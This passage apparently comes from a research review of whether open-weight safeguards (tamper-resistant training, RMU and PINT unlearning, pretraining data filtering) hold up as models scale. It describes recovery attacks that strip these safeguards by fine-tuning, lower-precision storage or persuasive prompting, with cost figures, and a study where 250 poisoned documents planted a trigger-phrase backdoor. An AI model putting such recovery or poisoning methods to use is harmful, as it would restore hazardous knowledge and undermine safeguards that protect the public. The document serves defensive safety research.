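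Qi and colleagues estimated that one 1,000-step attack on the TAR model takes about 9 × 10^17 arithmetic operations. At the same compute per step, training an 8-billion-parameter model with TAR would take about 5 × 10^19 operations, and training a 405-billion-parameter model would take about 3 × 10^21. The last figure is very rough, but pretraining a model of that size on 15 trillion tokens takes about 3.6 × 10^25 operations, so TAR would add less than 0.01%.

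Tamirisa and colleagues used eight A100 processors for a model with 8 billion parameters. If the number of processors grows in proportion to model size, a model with 405 billion parameters would need about 405 of them, costing $7.7 million at the price given earlier. That cost alone would stop most universities but not a large company.

A developer might also need longer simulations. Tamirisa and colleagues varied the length of their simulated attacks from 8 steps to 64 and found that longer ones gave longer-lasting protection. Simulating all 500 steps of their test attacks would take nearly eight times as much simulated fine-tuning as they used, and an attacker could respond by training for 1,000. The damage to the model is probably the bigger obstacle for a company, since customers would not accept a model that had lost most of its mathematical ability.

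### Whether failures transfer better than successes

A claim of durability covers every attack within some budget, so one effective attack refutes it, but no number of failed attacks can prove it. Six of the 26 biosecurity attacks on TAR raised accuracy above 50%. Suppose each of those six had only an even chance of doing so on a much larger model, while each of the other 20 had a 95% chance of failing again. If the outcomes were independent, there would be a 98% chance (1 − 0.5^6) that at least one of the six worked, but only a 36% chance (0.95^20) that all of the other 20 failed. So the finding that TAR can be broken would almost certainly transfer, while the finding that it resists the other 20 attacks probably wouldn't, even though each failed attack was much more likely to repeat its result than each successful one.

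The attacks are unlikely to be fully independent, however, because many of the 26 are close variants of one another. If the six all worked or failed together, and so did the 20, the probabilities would be 50% and 95%, and success would transfer better than failure. The true probabilities presumably lie between these and the ones that assume independence, so counting attacks does not show whether success or failure transfers better.

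A better argument, made by Zloczower and colleagues, is that the defender has to commit to a defence before release, while the attacker can look at the weights first and then decide how long to train. That is true of an open model of any size. Mathematical results could be stronger still, because a proof applies to both large and small models if its assumptions hold for both, which an experiment at 8 billion parameters cannot establish. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) claims to establish fundamental limits on some training-time defences for open models, and recommends exploring cryptography and changes in model architecture instead.

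However, a defence may fail at 8 billion parameters because the model is too small for it. TAR has to make one set of weights both useful for ordinary work and resistant to attack, and a larger model may have more capacity for both. Kuo and colleagues found some evidence for this. On a measure of how closely answers to ordinary requests match reference answers, TAR lowered scores by 6.1 points at 1 billion parameters, 3.7 at 3 billion and 2.7 at 8 billion. If the drop keeps shrinking with scale, a frontier developer could weight tamper resistance far more heavily in training, and simulate far longer attacks, than an academic team working on a small model. Howe and colleagues' finding that larger models need fewer rounds of adversarial training also suggests that scale could help. If so, the failures at 8 billion parameters would reflect only a weak version of the idea, trained with limited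 resources.

Failures do not transfer reliably even between models of similar size. VAA failed on Llama 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 but mostly held up on Zephyr. Extrapolating from the first three models would have overestimated how harmful Zephyr became.

This is a good reason to continue research on tamper-resistant training. It is a much weaker reason to expect any existing defence to protect a large open model, because the evidence that the drawbacks shrink with model size comes from only three small sizes, and larger models in most families seem to learn harmful behaviour faster. With open weights, a defence that breaks at 8 billion parameters will probably break at 400 billion too, but it is unclear whether one that holds at 8 billion would still hold at 400 billion.

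A company that sells fine-tuning of a closed model decides how long its customers can train. A defence that lasts 500 steps but fails by 1,000 is inadequate for an open model, but it might be quite useful to a company that stops every run at 300.

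## Unlearning hazardous knowledge in models of different sizes

Unlearning is meant to remove hazardous knowledge from a model so that users can extract little of it if the model's refusals fail. The best-known method for this is RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), which Li and colleagues introduced along with the WMDP benchmark.

### How RMU works

A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which passes a long list of numbers, its activations, on to the next. RMU disrupts the activations for hazardous text partway through:

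1. Choose an intermediate layer, usually the seventh, and draw one random direction u, which then stays fixed.
2. Run forget-set text through the model and measure how far the activations at that layer are from the point c × u, where c sets how far out the target lies.
3. Run retain-set text through the model and through a frozen copy of the original, and measure how far apart the two sets of activations are.
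4. Adjust the weights of a few nearby layers to reduce both distances, and repeat.

In the notation used for TAR, and leaving out a constant, the loss is

L = average over the forget set of ‖h_θ(x) − c × u‖² + α × average over the retain set of ‖h_θ(x) − h_0(x)‖²

where α sets how much the retain set counts. If the training succeeds, the later layers receive nearly the same signal for every hazardous passage, and they can't work out a correct answer from it.

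Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk (2026), in *Forget What Comes Next*, point out that the first half of this loss penalizes both the distance between the activations' mean and the target and the activations' spread around that mean. Suppose the activations were single numbers, 1 and 3, and the target was 10. The average squared distance to the target is (81 + 49) / 2 = 65, which is the squared distance from the mean to the target (64) plus the variance (1). To bring this half of the loss to zero, RMU has to move the activations to the target and make them identical.

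Unlearning with RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) can destroy knowledge closely related to what it is meant to remove. Shkabrii and colleagues taught a 1-billion-parameter model the occupations and university subjects of 1,024 invented people, then used RMU to make it forget some of the occupations. The model forgot them, but its accuracy on the same people's subjects fell from 99% to 19%. This could matter a good deal for biology, where dangerous and ordinary knowledge overlap.

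### Why near-chance accuracy does not show removal

On Zephyr, RMU cut accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 64.4% to 29.9%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge in 57 subjects, fell by only one point. But in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) recovered most of the missing knowledge, raising accuracy to as much as 64.7%, with methods that could not have retaught it to the model.

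A multiple-choice score measures only one use of a model's knowledge, which is picking a letter from A to D. A model that learned to answer A to every biology question would score 25% with all its knowledge intact, if each letter were correct equally often. RMU's effect is less crude than this, but the score doesn't distinguish the two cases.

A very low score can be a warning sign. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang, 2026) tested several methods on a 7-billion-parameter model that had memorized Harry Potter books. On a 100-point measure of word-for-word reproduction, the model scored 99.7 before unlearning, while a model that had never trained on the books scored 14.5. After unlearning with a method called SimNPO, the score was 0, well below that of the model that had never trained on the books. Storing the weights at lower precision, which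 people routinely do to save memory, then raised the score to 71.3. RMU's score fell slightly in the same test, from 11.1 to 8.4, so a method can apparently withstand one kind of recovery and fail against another.

The ideal comparison for an unlearned model is a model retrained from scratch without the forget set. If the unlearned model relearns the material much faster than the retrained model learns it for the first time, some of it must have remained. Qiu and colleagues explain that this comparison is usually impossible for language models because full retraining costs too much and outside auditors can't get the training data. For WMDP, researchers therefore have to use the chance rate as the target instead. Small models taught invented facts have a retrained counterpart, which is a good reason to study them even though the facts are harmless.

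Later work has not solved the problem. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) again found unlearned models vulnerable to retraining, and *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites recovery rates above 88% for leading methods. The 2026 paper suggests that existing methods separate forget-set from retain-set activations mainly along a few dominant directions, where further training easily reverses the changes. Changes along minor directions last better, so the paper proposes a method that makes changes along both.

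### What remains in larger models

In *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025) trained four models of 20 to 210 million parameters from scratch on the biographies of 10,000 invented people and on questions about half of them. They then used unlearning to suppress the answers to questions about some people in the other half, such as who employed them. Afterwards they checked whether the model could still answer those questions and whether it could still complete the matching sentence in the biography.

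In the smallest model, accuracy on the questions fell below 20%, but much of the biography text survived. The survival rate was about 20 percentage points higher for people whose biographies had appeared ten times as often in training. As the models grew, they suppressed the answers more effectively and kept more of the text.

Krishnan and colleagues conclude that complete erasure gets harder as models get larger. But their forget set contained only the questions, not the biographies, so a larger model may just learn more precisely what the training rewarded, which was to stop answering questions. The knowledge is still there either way, but if precision is the reason, a broader forget set might remove it. The largest of these models is also less than a thirtieth the size of a 7-billion-parameter model.

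A study of unlearning knowledge about real people supports the same conclusion. In *Reinforcement Unlearning via Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Zaradoukas, Prenkaj and Kasneci (2026) rewarded Qwen2.5 models of 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters for answers that avoided a list of terms connected with a famous person. After unlearning, the larger models scored higher on all three kinds of question about the people they were trained to forget, while general abilities stayed about the same at every size.

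Zaradoukas and colleagues take this to mean that unlearning is harder in larger models. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because a larger model could probably answer more questions about these people before unlearning. Their method also had a fairly small effect in their main experiment, where it lowered the question-answering score of a different model, with 3.8 billion parameters, only from 0.523 to 0.422. If it lowers scores by about that much at every size, the scores afterwards mostly reflect how well each model scored before.

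Di Gennaro and colleagues measured learning and unlearning separately, and got a different answer. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models of 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on facts about invented authors, then unlearned a tenth of the material. At each stage they fitted

s(N) = C × N^a

where s is a score, N is the number of parameters, and C and a are constants. During learning, a was 0.269 for answers to the original questions and 0.111 for answers to paraphrased ones. So across the 14-fold range of sizes, the first score roughly doubled (14^0.269 ≈ 2.0) and the second rose by about a third (14^0.111 ≈ 1.3). Larger models learned more, and they especially learned to repeat the exact wording.

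After unlearning, most of this difference was gone. For the two methods tested, *a* was between −0.04 and 0.02, a change of −10% to +5% from the smallest model to the largest. The fits were poor (R² between 0.34 and 0.45), so the data show at most that leftover knowledge was roughly flat, and they do not establish a scaling law for it. General usefulness rose much more clearly, by about 50% over the same range.

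This is encouraging because it suggests that a larger model can forget as much and lose less, but there are two reasons for caution. First, one method, MASC, stops training when a set share of the forgotten words no longer dominate the model's predictions, which partly builds in similar results at every size. (SimNPO has no such rule, and its results were also flat.) Second, the leftover score on the original questions, about 0.4, is close to that of a Llama 2 model that had never seen these authors, since any sensible answer shares some words with the correct one. Once every model is near that floor, the score can't show which has more hidden knowledge.

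### Recovery in two subject areas

Shah, Hu and Le (2025), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, tested how much unlearned knowledge models reveal when prompted more persuasively. They used four models with 2.7 to 13 billion parameters and two subjects, Harry Potter and US senators from 2000 to 2010. One of their two unlearning methods trains the model to give generic continuations in place of the facts. The other, gradient ascent, runs training in reverse to make the facts less likely, with a penalty for changing anything else.

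They measured recovery as the rise in correct answers under persuasive wording divided by the share correct under direct wording. For Harry Potter, recovery fell as models grew, with correlations of −0.92 and −0.96 for the two methods. For senators, it rose with model size under the generic-answer method (+0.87) and was nearly flat under gradient ascent (−0.12).

The table shows one case of each trend, with the share of correct answers under direct and then persuasive wording.

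| Model | Harry Potter, gradient ascent | Relative rise | Senators, generic answers | Relative rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 2.7 billion | 4.3% → 20.7% | 381% | 6.0% → 5.7% | −5% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 9.0% → 25.3% | 181% | 6.0% → 8.3% | 38% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 16.0% → 33.0% | 106% | 38.0% → 43.0% | 13% |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 16.0% → 31.7% | 98% | 30.3% → 48.7% | 61% |

The Harry Potter trend in the table comes almost entirely from the choice of measure. Persuasive wording added 16 or 17 percentage points in every model. The relative rise shrinks with model size only because the larger models were already answering more of the direct questions, which doesn't suggest better unlearning. The opposite happened for the senators under gradient ascent, where the relative rise was flat but the rise in percentage points grew from 5 in the smallest model to 17 in the largest.

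Four models are also so few that a correlation of 0.87 or stronger, in either direction, would turn up by chance about 13% of the time. The training recipe seems to matter at least as much as size. After unlearning with the same method, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters answered 6% of the direct questions about senators, while Llama 3.1 with 8 billion answered 38%. It is doubtful that these four models show a trend at all, and Shah and colleagues leave open whether the trends they report continue to frontier scale.

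### A test at 70 billion parameters

In November 2026, Shkabrii and colleagues reported a test on a much larger model, Llama-3-70B, using their own method, PINT, instead of RMU. PINT weakens the statistical link between the model's activations and the next word of forget-set text, so the activations no longer help predict that word. It holds retain-set activations in place much as RMU does, but it doesn't need to push forget-set activations together. In the test with invented people, PINT left accuracy on university subjects at 97%.

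On the 70-billion-parameter model, PINT lowered accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions from 53.0% to 27.6%, while MMLU accuracy fell only from 75.2% to 75.0%. If a model can answer a share k of the questions and guesses the rest, its expected accuracy is 0.25 + 0.75k. By this formula, the share it could answer without guessing fell from about 37% to 3.5%.

The basic effect, a near-chance score with little loss of general ability, seems to carry over to a model roughly ten times the usual size. But the small loss on MMLU is an average. If all 57 subjects counted equally, one could lose 11 points while the others lost nothing, and the average would fall by only 0.2 points. Subjects close to the forget set, such as ordinary computer security, are the ones to check for damage.

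It is unknown whether PINT removed the knowledge, because Shkabrii and colleagues did not test whether fine-tuning could recover it at any model size. PINT left fewer forgotten words readable from the activations than any other method, but this test used a 1-billion-parameter model and facts about invented authors. The researchers state that passing current benchmarks doesn't prove the information is beyond recovery. RMU's score on Zephyr had been nearly as good as PINT's.

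Howe and colleagues and Bowen and colleagues both found that larger models tend to learn more from each example. In a recovery test, a 70-billion-parameter model might therefore relearn hazardous material quickly even if unlearning had removed it completely, so fast relearning alone would not show that the knowledge had remained. Testers could allow for this by measuring how fast the same model learns equally obscure material that it never knew.

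Such tests are uncommon partly because they require a lot of computing resources. PINT needs a frozen copy of the original model alongside the one being modified, and at 70 billion parameters the two take about 280 gigabytes. Finding good settings is even more demanding. Shkabrii and colleagues tried about 2,400 configurations to compare methods on models of up to 7 billion parameters, which took roughly 2,000 hours on H100 processors. The same search on a 70-billion-parameter model would take at least ten times as long.

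### Why the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement arises because studies test different kinds of knowledge. Researchers teach a model invented facts through brief fine-tuning on a few fixed phrasings, whereas a model learns real hazardous knowledge from many texts during pretraining. A method can work well on one kind and badly on the other. When Di Gennaro and colleagues applied RMU to a benchmark of invented authors, the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones fell only from 0.98 to 0.92. A model that had never been trained on those authors scored 0.40. Anyone choosing a method on that benchmark would have rejected RMU, although it brings WMDP scores close to chance.

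How often a fact appeared in pretraining also affects how easily it can be unlearned. Krishnan and colleagues also unlearned real facts, such as capital cities and who wrote particular books, from OLMo-7B, whose training data is public. They removed rare facts faster and more completely than common ones, which had appeared at least 100 times as often. Newer and larger models often train on more text, which will contain a given fact more times, so this repetition may partly explain apparent effects of size. The most dangerous details are presumably rare, which should make them easier to unlearn than capital cities, but they depend on a great deal of common scientific knowledge.

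Larger models also memorize more, so whether unlearning seems harder in them depends on the measure. Suppose unlearning lowers a small model's score on a set of questions from 40% to 10% and a large model's from 80% to 20%. The large model looks harder to unlearn because its remaining score is twice as high, but easier because it lost twice as many points. Both models lost three quarters of their original score, so size may make no difference. Readers need at least each model's score before unlearning to choose between these descriptions.

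The sharpest conflict, between the flat results on Qwen2.5 and the widening gap in the small biography models, may be only apparent. Di Gennaro and colleagues measured whether the models had stopped giving the answers, and Krishnan and colleagues also measured whether related text had survived. Both results could be right if larger models hide the answers about as well as smaller ones but retain more of the underlying knowledge. For an open model, the retained knowledge is what matters, because anyone can later change the weights.

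The unlearning method may matter more here than model size. Shah and colleagues scored each question by how strongly the people and things it mentioned were linked to the rest of the subject. Before unlearning, models answered the well-connected questions more often. The generic-answer method weakened this pattern, while gradient ascent reversed it in all eight combinations of model and subject. They infer that the generic-answer method mostly suppresses answers, while gradient ascent disrupts the knowledge itself. The largest model's results fit this account. Averaged over all wordings, its accuracy on senators fell from 55.5% to 50.6% under the generic-answer method and to 29.4% under gradient ascent.

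None of these studies tested the recovery of hazardous knowledge in models of more than one size. Running RMU and PINT on the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3, with the same recovery test throughout, would give better evidence about transfer than another comparison of scores measured right after unlearning.

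## Filtering hazardous text out of pretraining data

Pretraining data filtering should last better than unlearning, because the model never learns the hazardous knowledge, but it is expensive to study. A researcher can test an unlearning method on an existing model, but testing a filter means pretraining at least two models, one with the filter and one without. The main experiments therefore stop at about 7 billion parameters, and most of the evidence on how filtering's effects change with model size comes from models of 3 billion or fewer.

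### Filtering at 6.9 billion parameters

For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues pretrained several models with 6.9 billion parameters and the same architecture as Pythia. Each model trained on 500 billion tokens of general web text, then on 50 billion tokens with more instructional and specialist material. After this training, the unfiltered model could answer half of WMDP's biology questions, so it had learned some of the knowledge a filter would aim to keep out.

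They designed a filter with two stages:

1. A program searches each document for terms on a blocklist, which a language model compiled from about 24,000 documents on biothreat-related subjects. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the web text, pass straight through.
2. A small classifier reads the remaining documents and rejects those it scores as hazardous.

The classifier added less than 1% to the compute used for training. For the web text, O'Brien and colleagues dropped every document that the blocklist flagged, 8.4% of the total, without using the classifier. They used it only in a milder filter for the last 50 billion tokens, where it cut the share of documents removed from 9.4% to 5.0%. Much of what the blocklist removes must therefore be harmless.

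Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions, so O'Brien and colleagues used two edited versions of the test. The first dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. The filtered models scored lower on it than the unfiltered model, as intended, but higher than models with circuit breakers. In the second version, models rated each answer without seeing the alternatives, and the filtered models scored about as well as chance. Filtering did not reduce general ability.

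The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of biothreat-related text, more than ten times as much as the best post-training defences in the study did. Fine-tuning on unrelated text quickly undid the circuit breakers but had no effect on the filtered models. These results are good evidence that the filtered models lacked the hazardous knowledge.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that a run of 10,000 steps costs about $50. O'Brien and colleagues accept that the computing is cheap, but suggest that the real obstacle may be collecting good training text. Building WMDP and its accompanying datasets cost over $200,000.

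The filter also did not stop models from using hazardous text supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions, each paired with a scientific abstract that contained the answer, and the filtered models did well when given the abstract. Adding circuit breakers largely prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood both fine-tuning and supplied text together.

Filtering seems to work better for knowledge than for behaviour. When Maini and colleagues trained models only on the safest web text, harmful requests succeeded slightly more often after fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model can become willing to help with harmful requests from almost any text, but learns precise scientific facts from a small number of documents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also describes filtering as more effective for broad domains of knowledge than for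 narrower behaviours.

### Filtering single tokens

O'Brien and colleagues tested only one model size. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models at six sizes, from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Such small models know too little about weapons for a direct test, so Rathi and Radford used medicine as a proxy for hazardous knowledge and biology as the closely related subject to preserve.

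They compared dropping whole documents with filtering individual tokens. About 77% of the documents in their corpus contained some medical tokens, but only about half the tokens in the documents their classifier flagged as medical were medical. A document filter therefore removes non-medical text and still misses medical passages in the documents it keeps.

Both forms of token filtering, masking and removal, kept the model from learning to predict medical tokens. Masking left the tokens in the text as context, while removal replaced them with a blank placeholder. At 1.8 billion parameters, all the filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams. Scores outside medicine stayed about the same, except for a small drop in biology with token filtering.

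In the best-known result, a 1.8-billion-parameter model trained with token removal used more than 7,000 times as much compute as an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. This ratio, called the effective compute slowdown, was about 30 for document filtering. It grew with model size for both methods.

### Working through the 7,000-fold slowdown

Training takes about 6 × parameters × tokens arithmetic operations. Rathi and Radford used compute-optimal training, which usually means about 20 tokens per parameter. Their largest model would then have trained on about 36 billion tokens, using

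6 × (1.8 × 10^9) × (3.6 × 10^10) ≈ 4 × 10^20 operations

Dividing the filtered model's compute by each slowdown gives the compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same medical loss. The last column shows that model's size, assuming 20 tokens per parameter.

| Filter on the 1.8-billion-parameter model | Slowdown | Compute for the unfiltered match | Size of the unfiltered match |
|---|---|---|---|
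| Whole documents | 30 | 1.3 × 10^19 | 330 million |
| Token removal | 7,000 | 5.7 × 10^16 | 22 million |

So the model with token removal predicts medical text about as well as an ordinary model with roughly an eightieth of its parameters.

The figure for token removal is less certain than the one for document filtering. Rathi and Radford found the matching compute by drawing a curve of loss against compute for their unfiltered models. The smallest model in the series, with 61 million parameters, used about 4.5 × 10^17 operations. The match for document filtering lies well within the curve's range, but the match for token removal is about eight times below its lower end. Unless the curve included a smaller model, the figure of 7,000 is partly an extrapolation. The fitted range directly supports a slowdown of more than about 900 times, which is still very large and equals the ratio of compute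 between the largest and smallest runs.

### How far away a frontier run is

The extrapolation to larger models is much longer. By the same rule, the 405-billion-parameter Llama model took about 90,000 times as many operations as Rathi and Radford's largest model. Companies seldom publish figures for closed models, but *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) uses 1 trillion parameters as a reference point. Training a model of that size on 20 tokens per parameter would take 1.2 × 10^26 operations, 300,000 times as many as Rathi and Radford's largest model. The experiments span about three orders of magnitude in compute, and such a run would be another five and a half beyond them.

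Suppose the trend did continue. Let the medical loss be A × C^(−α) for unfiltered models and B × C^(−β) for filtered ones, where C is compute and A, B, α and β are constants. Rathi and Radford found that β is smaller than α, so filtered models improve more slowly. Setting the two losses equal gives

slowdown = (B / A)^(1/α) × C^(1 − β/α)

The growth therefore depends on the ratio of β to α. With two made-up ratios, and starting from 7,000 at 1.8 billion parameters, a run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations would give:

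| β/α | Slowdown | Size of the unfiltered match |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 87,000 | 3.4 billion |
| 0.5 | 3.8 million | 510 million |

The two slowdowns differ by a factor of 44, so a small error in the fitted slopes would make the prediction nearly useless. The last column matters more for safety. In both cases the slowdown is much larger than 7,000, but the filtered frontier model still knows far more medicine than the filtered 1.8-billion-parameter model, which matched a model with 22 million parameters. So a filter can become relatively more effective with scale even as the filtered models become more knowledgeable.

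Some independent evidence supports the direction of the trend. Maiwald and colleagues removed viral proteins from the training data of protein models, which learn from sequences of amino acids much as language models learn from text. In models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the performance gap between filtered and unfiltered models on viral proteins grew with model size. Maiwald and colleagues also cite a study that found the same trend in language models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

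In the closest thing to a frontier test, however, Casper and colleagues report that filtering was ineffective in gpt-oss, a family of open-weight OpenAI models that includes one with about 120 billion parameters. The result is hard to interpret because developers rarely disclose how much data they filtered or how much compute they spent on filtering. A poor filter could explain the result as easily as the model's size could.

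Medicine may also be unusually easy to filter, because it is broad and Rathi and Radford could remove it while keeping most of science. Casper and colleagues note that filtering has worked less well for niche scientific topics, and that it may work poorly where harmful and useful knowledge overlap closely, as in cybersecurity. A trend measured on medicine might therefore not hold for weapons knowledge, even at the same model size.

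### Relearning as a count and as a share

Rathi and Radford also measured how much fine-tuning on medical text each model needed to match the unfiltered one. As a share of pretraining compute, this amount fell as models grew for every safeguard, and it fell fastest for the unlearning method RMU. At 1.8 billion parameters, token removal took 13 times as many tokens to undo as RMU, masking took 3 times as many, and document filtering took only 1.5 times as many.

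It would be easy to read the falling share as a sign that larger filtered models are easier to attack. But pretraining compute grows so fast with model size that the share can fall while the amount of fine-tuning rises. If relearning takes T tokens and a model has N parameters and 20N pretraining tokens, then

share = (6 × N × T) / (6 × N × 20N) = T / 20N

If T stays the same, a model ten times larger has a share ten times smaller. The share stays level only if T grows in proportion to the model's size.

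*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) repeated much of the experiment and published the token counts. The shares below are in tokens per million pretraining tokens and assume exactly 20 pretraining tokens per parameter.

| Parameters | Document filtering: tokens | Share (per million) | Token removal: tokens | Share (per million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 130,000 | 58 | 160,000 | 71 |
| 224 million | 120,000 | 27 | 180,000 | 40 |
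| 521 million | 120,000 | 12 | 180,000 | 17 |
| 1.03 billion | 100,000 | 5 | 230,000 | 11 |

With token removal, the count rose by 44% from the smallest model to the largest, while the share fell by 84%. The compute for the attack rose about 13-fold, because each token costs more to process in a larger model. One set of results can therefore show relearning getting slightly harder, much easier or much harder. (Glarou and Jaggi filtered more heavily at the largest size, which may explain the last rise in the count.)

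An attacker has to pay for data and compute, so the absolute amounts are better guides to the risk than their share of the pretraining total. The share is still fair for comparing safeguards at a single model size, where that total is the same for every method. RMU's 13-fold disadvantage is therefore a real difference at 1.8 billion parameters, but the falling curves don't show that filtering becomes less effective as models grow.

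Maiwald and colleagues found that the share rose with model size, which they describe as contrary to Rathi and Radford. They trained every model on the same 315 billion tokens, so the share is proportional to the token count. Converting their compute figures into tokens gives roughly 0.3 to 0.5 billion for the model with 150 million parameters, 1.1 to 1.2 billion at 650 million and 0.8 to 1.3 billion at 3 billion. The count clearly rose between the first two models, but the range for the third is too wide to show whether it kept rising. Recovery cost less than $80 even for the largest model.

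Glarou and Jaggi's results for RMU look different too. At every model size, undoing RMU took 1.3 to 1.5 times as many tokens as undoing document filtering. But they applied RMU to a model already trained on filtered data, whereas Rathi and Radford treated it as an alternative to filtering. The two findings are compatible, because RMU may be a weak replacement for filtering and still add a little protection when combined with it.

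In their own method, they pretrained the model on filtered text and, at regular intervals, trained it to get worse at predicting some of the medical documents they had removed. Compared with document filtering alone, relearning then took 3 times as many tokens at 113 million parameters and 20 times as many at 1.03 billion, with little loss of general ability. If this trend continued, the defence would work better on larger models than tests on small ones suggest, which is unusual among the safeguards considered so far. However, the 20-fold improvement amounted to only 2.1 million tokens.

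That is far less than the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, probably because the two studies used different tests of relearning. Glarou and Jaggi stopped when the model could predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model, which it may have managed largely by picking up the papers' vocabulary and style. *Deep Ignorance* tested whether the model could answer difficult factual questions. Relearning figures from different papers should be plotted on the same curve only if the papers used the same test.

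### Whether larger models need more accurate filters

Every filter misses some hazardous documents, and if larger models learn from fewer examples, those documents might matter more as models grow. The strongest evidence for this concern comes from research on planting backdoors in models by poisoning their training data.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* describes 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. One hundred documents planted in the training data were too few to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, but 250 were enough at every size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest. The researchers found a similar pattern when they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and GPT-3.5 Turbo.

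If a fixed number of documents were enough to teach a model hazardous knowledge, whatever the size of the corpus, filters would have to miss a smaller share of them as corpora grew. Suppose one document in 10,000 is hazardous, documents average 1,000 tokens, and a model becomes dangerous once 250 hazardous documents get through. A corpus of 550 billion tokens has 55,000 hazardous documents, so the filter must miss fewer than 1 in 220. A corpus of 15 trillion tokens has 1.5 million, so the filter must miss fewer than 1 in 6,000.

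This seems to conflict with Rathi and Radford's finding that filtering gets more effective with scale. They used the same token classifier at every model size, and it disagreed with their reference labels about 11% of the time. Their larger models must therefore have trained on more leaked medical text, yet the slowdown still grew with scale.

The two findings can both be true, because the slowdown is relative to an unfiltered model that is also improving. Suppose a small model learns 1,000 dangerous facts without filtering and 200 with it, while a large model learns 10,000 without filtering and 600 with it. The filter prevents 80% of the learning in the small model and 94% in the large one, but the large filtered model still knows three times as many dangerous facts as the small filtered one. The percentage measures how much the filter achieves, but a decision about whether the large model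 is safe to release should be based on the 600 dangerous facts it still knows.

The experiments also involve different kinds of learning. All 250 planted documents taught one simple association, and nothing else in the training data contradicted it. A set of 250 leaked medical documents might cover 250 subjects, with too little about any of them for the model to learn much. The poisoning researchers leave open whether more complex behaviours need more examples. Their result is therefore a reason to worry about single, compact facts that several leaked documents repeat. A model could easily learn a few of those without a noticeable change in its average loss on medical text.

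*Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) reports a power-law relationship between model size and how frequently a fact must appear in the training data for the model to learn it. If this threshold frequency falls in proportion to N^(−γ), where N is model size, while the training data grows in proportion to N, the number of appearances needed changes as N^(1 − γ). A γ of 1 would give a constant number, as in the poisoning experiments. With a γ above 1, larger models would need fewer appearances, and a filter would have to improve even faster than in the example above.

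Rathi and Radford tested how filter errors affect models of up to 521 million parameters by randomly flipping some of the classifier's labels. Even a small increase in a low error rate made filtering much less effective, while further errors did progressively less damage. Small changes in accuracy therefore matter most when a filter is already good, as a frontier developer's presumably would be. Developers could also train the model so that mislabelled hazardous text affects only a removable part of the network.

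A developer could also flag text more aggressively and accept the loss of more harmless material. Rathi and Radford found that larger models tolerate this better because they can learn ordinary subjects from what remains. But heavier filtering still made the models worse in all areas, and work on filtering for quality suggests that this loss of capability may grow with scale. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) draws on more than 500 models and finds that small training runs do best on the top 3% of documents, while runs with 1,000 times as much compute do best on the top 30%. Mohri and colleagues found that, with enough training, models of 330 million parameters or more did better on raw web text than on any of five filtered versions.

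Those filters removed far more text than a safety filter would, so dropping an extra few per cent may reduce performance only modestly. More worryingly for safety, Mohri and colleagues found that large models benefited even from extra documents with the words in random order, perhaps because related words still appeared together. If so, a large model could learn more than a small one from the fragments of hazardous text that a token filter leaves behind.

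Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether larger models need more extensive filtering. Researchers could help answer it by letting a known number of documents about particular harmless facts through a filter, training models of several sizes on the filtered data, and testing each model on each fact. Until someone does this, frontier developers would take a risk by assuming that a filter with the same error rate will keep hazardous knowledge out of a larger model equally well.

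### Inferring or looking up the missing knowledge

A perfect filter might still fail if a model can work out what it hasn't read. Casper and colleagues cite research in which language models inferred general facts from indirect evidence scattered across their training data. The protein models offer a rough measure of this effect. As they grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, models trained on no viral proteins improved 36% as much as unfiltered models (range 13% to 60%) at predicting the effects of mutations in those proteins. This improvement must have come from related patterns elsewhere in biology, though the filter had left in some close relatives of the viral proteins.

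Hazardous knowledge probably varies in how easy it is to infer. A strong model might derive something that follows from textbook chemistry, but it could hardly guess the outcome of an obscure experiment. The existing tests provide little evidence about this, because they mainly measure recall or how well the model predicts text, and the models tested are poor at long chains of reasoning. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that the trend could reverse in sufficiently capable models, which might learn dangerous skills from a few leaked samples or from examples in the prompt. Testing only models that lack such abilities cannot show whether the trend would reverse.

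Looking information up is easier than inferring it. Casper and colleagues suggest that a filtered model might be worse at finding and judging sources, since human experts search their own field better than novices do, but they know of no direct test in large models. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person with the same search tool could find the material without a model's help. That is reassuring for a 6.9-billion-parameter model that can do little more than repeat what it finds, but less so for a frontier system that can combine many papers and apply them to a problem.

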